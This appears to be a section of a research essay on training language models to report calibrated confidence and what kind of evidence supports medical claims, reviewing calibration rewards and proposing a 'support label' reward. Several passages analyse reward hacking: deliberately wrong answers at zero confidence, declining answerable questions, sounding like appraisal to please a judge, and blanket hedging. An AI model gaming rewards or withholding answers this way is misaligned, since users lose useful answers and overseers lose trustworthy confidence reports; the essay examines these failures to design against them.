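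Models may use "Support unknown" too often if they can choose it freely. Huang and colleagues removed the "not applicable" option from their prompt because Claude 3.5 Sonnet overused it. It is safer to have a program assign "Support unknown" by fixed rules and have the assistant tell the reader which rule applied. For example, the assistant could say, "I found a trial of kelmora in people on blood thinners, but I couldn't open the results, so I don't know whether the combination is safe."

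## Training models to state what a claim rests on

Prompts and retrieved documents leave the model itself unchanged, but developers can also train a model to report how far its claims can be trusted. For example, researchers have trained models to state the probability that an answer is right. As of early December 2026, no published method appears to train a model directly to state what kind of evidence a claim rests on, so the reward for support labels described below is a proposal.

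### Why rewarding right answers encourages guessing

Models that reason step by step usually learn to do so through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For maths and factual questions, the score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing never scores worse than declining to answer, and a lucky guess gets the same score as an answer the model had good reason to give.

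One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Tan and colleagues describe a scheme by Kalai and colleagues in which a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. This teaches a model when to decline, but a user who gets an answer can't tell whether the model was 76% or 99% sure.

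### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence along with its answer, and scored both. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is:

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The second term is the penalty used in the Brier score. A right answer given with 80% confidence scores 1 − 0.2², or 0.96, and a wrong answer with the same confidence scores 0 − 0.8², or −0.64. At 10% confidence, a right answer scores 0.19 and a wrong one scores −0.01.

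Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right. The model does best on average by stating *p*, and its average reward is then:

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so the reward encourages both accuracy and honest confidence.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so uncertainty was often warranted. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers.

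| Training | Right on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Right on the other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and nearly eliminated the calibration error. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR greatly improved calibration, while ordinary training worsened it, but the remaining gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, averaging 21 percentage points. The RLCR-trained model could also give high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

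A model can reduce its calibration error a lot just by becoming less confident about everything. A model that was right 62.1% of the time on HotpotQA and always stated 62.1% confidence would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.235. The Brier score was 0.21 after RLCR, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, so most of the improvement could have come from a general drop in confidence. The rest came from telling right answers from wrong ones, which the RLCR model did moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.69.

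Prompting a model to analyse its uncertainty is much less effective than rewarding it for calibrated confidence. When the team told the ordinarily trained model to do this analysis before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. A separate model trained to predict which answers were right did nearly as well as RLCR, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on other datasets, but running two models takes more compute.

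### Rewards that a model can game

If the squared gap between stated confidence and correctness were the whole reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding a point for correctness removes this incentive, but only if the penalty for poor calibration isn't too large.

The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, illustrates the problem. For a stated confidence *q*, the penalty is −ln(*q*) if the answer is right and −ln(1 − *q*) if it is wrong, so it can grow without limit. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly and says so. Its average penalty is about 0.33, but it gains only 0.1 on average from being right, so it would score better by deliberately answering wrongly with confidence near zero. Under RLCR's reward, an honest attempt scores 0.01 on average, slightly more than the 0 for a deliberate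 mistake. RLCR's penalty, the squared gap between confidence and correctness, never exceeds 1, so the point for a correct answer is enough to outweigh it.

Tan and colleagues worked out the general conditions for a reward to be safe. For any given answer, reporting honest confidence must earn the most, and the average reward for doing so must never fall as the chance of being right rises. They also trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), with safe and unsafe rewards. The table gives its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs missing from each question. Questions were harder if the answer depended on a missing paragraph.

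| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Right answers, minus the squared gap (RLCR) | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Right answers, minus twice the squared gap | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Right answers, minus the logarithmic charge | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Squared gap alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the squared gap gives an honest attempt a negative expected reward whenever its chance of being right is below 50%, and the largest relative drop in accuracy was on the hard questions. Models trained on the unsafe rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence, even on easy questions. For a patient, that is better than a confident mistake, but a model that gives up on questions it could have answered correctly 40% of the time withholds useful answers.

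Some of the safe rewards penalize overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence, and models trained on them were generally less overconfident. A developer of medical software might prefer such a reward, but it can lower accuracy. The most cautious of these rewards reduced accuracy on the easy problems in one maths collection from 53% to 33%, though it made little difference on the other collections.

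### Other ways to train confidence

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets the model answer first, then adjusts only how it states its confidence, without reinforcement learning. When a model is about to write a number from 0 to 100, it assigns each number a probability of being written. ConfTuner converts each number to a fraction and squares its gap from the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the sum of these squared gaps, each weighted by the number's probability. If the answer is wrong and the model is 60% likely to write "90%" and 40% likely to write "50%", the penalty is 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.5², or about 0.59. The penalty is lowest, on average, when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right.

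Training three small models on HotpotQA to state their confidence as a percentage reduced their calibration error. Averaged over four unfamiliar sets of questions, the error fell from 0.23 to 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.38 to 0.21 for Ministral-8B, and from 0.31 to 0.25 for Qwen2.5-7B. The trained models also ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the untrained models did when asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead of a percentage. This is mildly encouraging for support labels, which are also words.

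In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) had models state two confidences, one in the answer and one in the reasoning that led to it. They added two penalties to RLCR's reward, one for a difference between the two confidences when the answer was right, and one for confidence in the reasoning when the answer was wrong. Qwen3-8B trained this way on maths had a calibration error of 0.17 on other subjects, compared with 0.22 for RLCR, and about the same accuracy (51.6% and 51.0%).

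Part of this gain may come from a built-in bias. With the extra penalties, the model no longer maximizes its reward by stating its true chance of being right. For example, if each penalty has a weight of 0.5, a model that is right half the time does best by stating about 44%. This bias helps when models are overconfident, as they usually are on unfamiliar subjects, but it would hurt a well-calibrated model.

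RL-ARC gives separate numbers for confidence in the reasoning and confidence in the conclusion, but it ties them together. It never checks the reasoning itself, and it penalises confidence in the reasoning whenever the conclusion is wrong. For a support label, the two must be independent, because good evidence about a mechanism is still good when a prediction drawn from it fails, as happened with flecainide.

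### Confidence markers in the training text

Developers could also change the text a model learns from. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens that models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Many of its questions come with written reasoning that uses symbols to mark steps as certain or uncertain. About a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, because a model trained only on confident answers would learn to always answer confidently.

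The researchers trained four models from scratch on this collection. They asked each model what it knew about 500 topics and had a different model check the first model's statements against Wikipedia. They compared answers whose reasoning contained mostly "certain" symbols with those containing mostly "uncertain" symbols in their reasoning.

| Model size (parameters) | Statements supported, mostly "certain" | Statements supported, mostly "uncertain" |
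|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 17% | 17% |
| 321 million | 35% | 25% |
| 594 million | 44% | 40% |
| 13 billion (1 billion active at a time) | 50% | 41% |

The symbols were somewhat informative in all but the smallest model, but with gaps of 4 to 10 points, a reader couldn't infer much from the symbol on a single answer. The largest model was also fairly good at declining to answer on topics it hadn't learned. It declined on 67% of topics outside its training articles, compared with 20% of topics inside them.

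SYNTH's symbols mark how sure the writer is but don't record what kind of study supports a statement. The same method could add that information, for instance by rewriting each sentence about a treatment to name the outcome researchers measured. A model would then see claims and their support together throughout its training, which ordinary text doesn't guarantee. Nobody has tested this, and if a model does the rewriting, its mistakes about the support would end up in the training text.

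### The gap between confidence and support

RLCR, ConfTuner and RL-ARC all train a model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Even a perfectly calibrated model can treat tested and untested drugs alike.

Methods that train a model's confidence also need questions with known answers, which rules out the claims that matter most here. If a supplement has never been tested for preventing strokes, a model's confidence that it does so can't be scored until someone runs the trial. But a literature search can already show that no trial has measured strokes. The best reason to train on support labels is that the correct label is often available long before anyone knows whether the claim is true.

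Igoe and colleagues come closest to training a model to judge scientific evidence. They tested existing models on biological hypotheses and also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 96,000 such hypotheses, rewarding it for accurate probabilities. The best version reached an AUROC of 0.820, versus 0.752 for Claude Opus 5, and its Brier score of 0.177 was clearly better than always answering 50% would score.

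They also measured whether each new result moved the model's probability by the right amount. When the untrained model answered without reasoning first, its probability changes were about eight times as large as the outcomes justified. One of the trained versions was close to correct, but its ranking of which results mattered most agreed only weakly with the experts' ranking, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.37 depending on the field.

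The model's training didn't transfer well to new fields. When the researchers trained it on two of the three fields and tested it on the third, its probabilities were still about right on average, but it lost much of its ability to rank true hypotheses above false ones. The average may have held up only because exactly half of the hypotheses in every field were true. A model trained to label drug claims might likewise estimate roughly what share of claims in education or climate policy had been tested, without being able to identify which ones.

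Three other methods reward a model for using evidence, but none of them rewards it for naming the kind:

- **Retrieving strong studies.** Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R³*, had another model place each retrieved document on a six-level hierarchy of evidence, and gave 6 points for the top level down to 1 for the bottom. A systematic review that measured the wrong outcome would still earn full marks.
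- **Agreeing with the sources.** *EvidenceRL* (2026) gives twice as much weight to agreement with the supplied evidence as to a correct answer. "Kelmora blocks an enzyme" would score well if a cell study supported it. The method also uses only the source that most strongly supports or contradicts a statement, so one clear study can hide several doubtful ones.
- **Following the steps of evidence-based medicine.** Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, rewarded a model at each step for asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it and reviewing the result.

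FaithMed is the most relevant of the three because a label requires appraisal. Clinicians helped write 26 yes-or-no criteria, which the team reduced to 15 by merging overlapping ones and dropping those that nearly every answer met or failed. A judging model then applied the relevant criteria to each step. On seven medical tests, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way got 61.2% of questions right, compared with 56.5% when trained on right answers alone. The share of appraisal criteria it met rose from 26.1% to 48.5%.

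The second gain is less convincing than the first because models can learn to satisfy a judge by writing sentences that sound like appraisal. The appraisal criteria also concern whether the evidence is relevant and supports the answer, which is a different question from whether anyone measured the outcome.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning, and should examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the possible responses to a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

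RLCR's reward would rank answers in the same order. A right answer scores 1 with full confidence and 0.84 with 60% confidence, while a wrong one scores −0.36 with 60% confidence and −1 with full confidence. If giving no answer scores 0, it ranks between the right and wrong answers. A reward for right answers alone would score both right answers the same, and would score both wrong answers the same as no answer.

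These rules are mainly about confidence, so they leave the same gap. An assistant that told a patient "this supplement probably prevents strokes, though I'm not certain" could be following both documents even if no study had counted strokes. A developer could close the gap by adding one sentence to ask the model to say when nobody has measured the outcome a claim is about.

### A reward for support labels

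Training on support labels could work as follows:

1. Give the model a claim that names the people, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome, sometimes with the relevant studies and sometimes without.
2. Ask it for a probability for each of the six labels, adding up to 100%.
3. Compare these with the right label using the several-label Brier score, and use the negative of the penalty as the reward.

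This example uses only two labels, "mechanism-only" and "demonstrated". Suppose a model's estimate is that a claim is 70% likely to be mechanism-only and 30% likely to be demonstrated. If it reports those figures, the penalty is (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3² = 0.18 if the claim is mechanism-only and 0.7² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98 if it is demonstrated. The average penalty, weighted by the model's estimate, is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42.

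| What the model reports | Penalty if mechanism-only | Penalty if demonstrated | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% mechanism-only, 30% demonstrated | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 50% for each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Certainly mechanism-only | 0 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Certainly demonstrated | 2 | 0 | 1.40 |

The penalty is smallest when the model reports its confidence honestly. It is larger for admitting complete ignorance, larger still for claiming certainty about the likelier label, and by far the largest for a confident overclaim.

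Rewarding a model for several probabilities at once has been done before. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give three possible answers to a question, each with its own confidence, and penalised the average squared gap between each confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). For questions with a single right answer, the confidences could add up to at most 100%. On a set of medical cases, the three answers included more correct diagnoses than three separate answers from a model trained with ordinary RLCR (0.77 per case compared with 0.65). However, the first of the three was right less often than the RLCR model's answer (43% compared with 55%). Labels should be easier than diagnoses because the model chooses from a short, fixed list and doesn't have to think of the candidates itself.

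A fixed list of labels also removes one way of gaming the reward. In RLCR, the model chooses the answer on which it will be judged. Here, someone else supplies the claim and the right label is always on the list, so the model can't protect its score by choosing an easy wrong answer. If the model were scored on claims from its own answers, it could again game the reward by writing only claims that are easy to label, such as "aspirin is a drug". Developers should therefore train on supplied claims first. If they later score the model's own answers, they should also reward it for covering what the user needs to know.

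The reward treats overclaims and underclaims of the same size alike. Adding an extra penalty for overclaims would train the model to report probabilities that differ from its actual estimates. Suppose developers also subtracted from the reward whatever probability the model had given to "demonstrated" each time the claim turned out to be mechanism-only. The model in the example, which estimates a 30% probability for "demonstrated", would then get the highest expected reward by reporting 12.5%. It is safer to train for honest probabilities and make the rule that turns them into a label more cautious, for instance by requiring 90% before the assistant may say "Outcome measured".

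Before trying reinforcement learning, developers should test supervised training, in which the model learns to predict the right label for each example. The standard loss for this training is the logarithmic score, which is also a proper scoring rule. It is safe here because the model can't change the claim. Igoe and colleagues' best version was trained this way, although the versions trained by reinforcement learning were better calibrated.

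### The training data

Sources such as systematic reviews and lists of reversals could supply both test and training examples, as long as no treatment appears in both sets. RLCR used 20,000 questions. There are probably enough demonstrated claims for a set of that size, but claims supported only by a mechanism would take much longer to collect. Matched pairs of fictional studies, like those for tarvexin, could make up the shortfall.

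When training prompts include no studies, the model has to rely on what it remembers. If it has never read about a trial, reward can't teach it the result, and rewarding it for the right label could teach it to guess. The Brier penalty reduces this risk because the model can spread its probability over several labels. Adding examples about fictional drugs with no studies attached, for which the right label is "Support unknown", would reduce it further.

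The mix of labels in the training data also affects the probabilities a model assigns. Suppose half of the training claims are demonstrated, but only a fifth of the claims in real use are. If the model assigns a claim an 80% probability of being demonstrated, the odds are 4 to 1, which is right for the training mix. In real use, the odds should be a quarter of that, or 1 to 1, so the probability is only 50%. Developers can make this correction if they know the mix in real use, which they could estimate by labelling the claims in a random sample of the assistant's answers.

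### How the training could fail, and how to check

The model might learn to label claims by their vocabulary, associating "placebo" with one label and "pathway" with another. Matched pairs that use the same words but differ in support would catch the simplest cases of this.

A stricter check is to test the model on a grading system it never saw in training. The system used by the International Agency for Research on Cancer would be a good choice because the agency's experts judge human, animal and mechanistic evidence separately. For the claim that a chemical causes cancer in people, adequate human studies would correspond to "Outcome measured", animal studies alone to "Indirect data", and studies of the mechanism alone to "Mechanism tested". The agency's evaluations concern harm rather than benefit and use different wording, so a model that had learned only the vocabulary of drug trials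 should do badly.

A second system could come from outside medicine. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses 770 claims from American national climate assessments, each with a confidence level assigned by experts. These claims would test whether a model can also judge the strength of evidence in another subject, but not whether it can name the kind of evidence. Few of them are rated low confidence.

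Two grading systems may also disagree because they measure different things. Before attributing a poor score to the model, researchers should check that people who have learned the six labels can apply them to the new system. They should also report both the model's calibration and how well it separates the labels there, since Igoe and colleagues' model stayed calibrated in a new field but lost much of its ability to separate labels.

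**The model hedges everything.** A model that says "may" about every treatment never overclaims, but it is useless to someone deciding whether to take a well-tested drug. Models may already lean this way. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) reports that phrases that feign hesitancy without real grounds for doubt were about twice as frequent in model-written text as in text by human experts or non-experts. Researchers can test for this by measuring, before and after training, how often the model hedges claims that large trials have settled and claims supported only by a mechanism. If hedging rises as much for the settled claims as for the others, the model has learned a cautious tone without learning to distinguish the two kinds of claim.

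**The labels are wrong or out of date.** A proper scoring rule trains a model to predict the labels it was given, including their errors. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of the claims of each kind at random. A model that would otherwise report a 70% chance of "mechanism-only" will learn to report 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. That error is small, but labelling mistakes are seldom random. If annotators regularly mistake surrogate outcomes for the outcomes that matter, the model will learn to do so too, and a test labelled by the same people won't reveal it. Two specialists should therefore independently relabel a sample using the original studies, and researchers should score the model against those labels.

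Labels that go out of date are an easier problem, because every training example can include a date, as in "As of March 2020, what supports the claim that hydroxychloroquine treats COVID-19?" Researchers can then find claims whose correct label changed after the model's training ended, show the model the new trial, and check whether it updates the label or repeats the one it memorised.

An assistant may label a claim without changing its prose to match. For example, it might write a paragraph claiming that a supplement prevents strokes, then label it "Reasoning only". To check for this, researchers can hide the label, ask people which label the paragraph implies, and compare their answers with the model's. Tools for spotting exaggeration might also help. *RIGOURATE* (2026) scores how far scientific claims go beyond their evidence, using a system trained to find the parts of a document that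 support a claim.

If the prose and the labels don't match, developers can reward the prose directly. Damani and colleagues describe a method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues in which a second model reads the first model's answer and infers how confident the first model is. The first model's reward depends on that inference. For support labels, the second model would instead infer whether anyone had measured the outcome, and the reward would be highest when it inferred the right label from the prose alone. Because the first model could learn to exploit the second model's quirks, the final test should use human readers.
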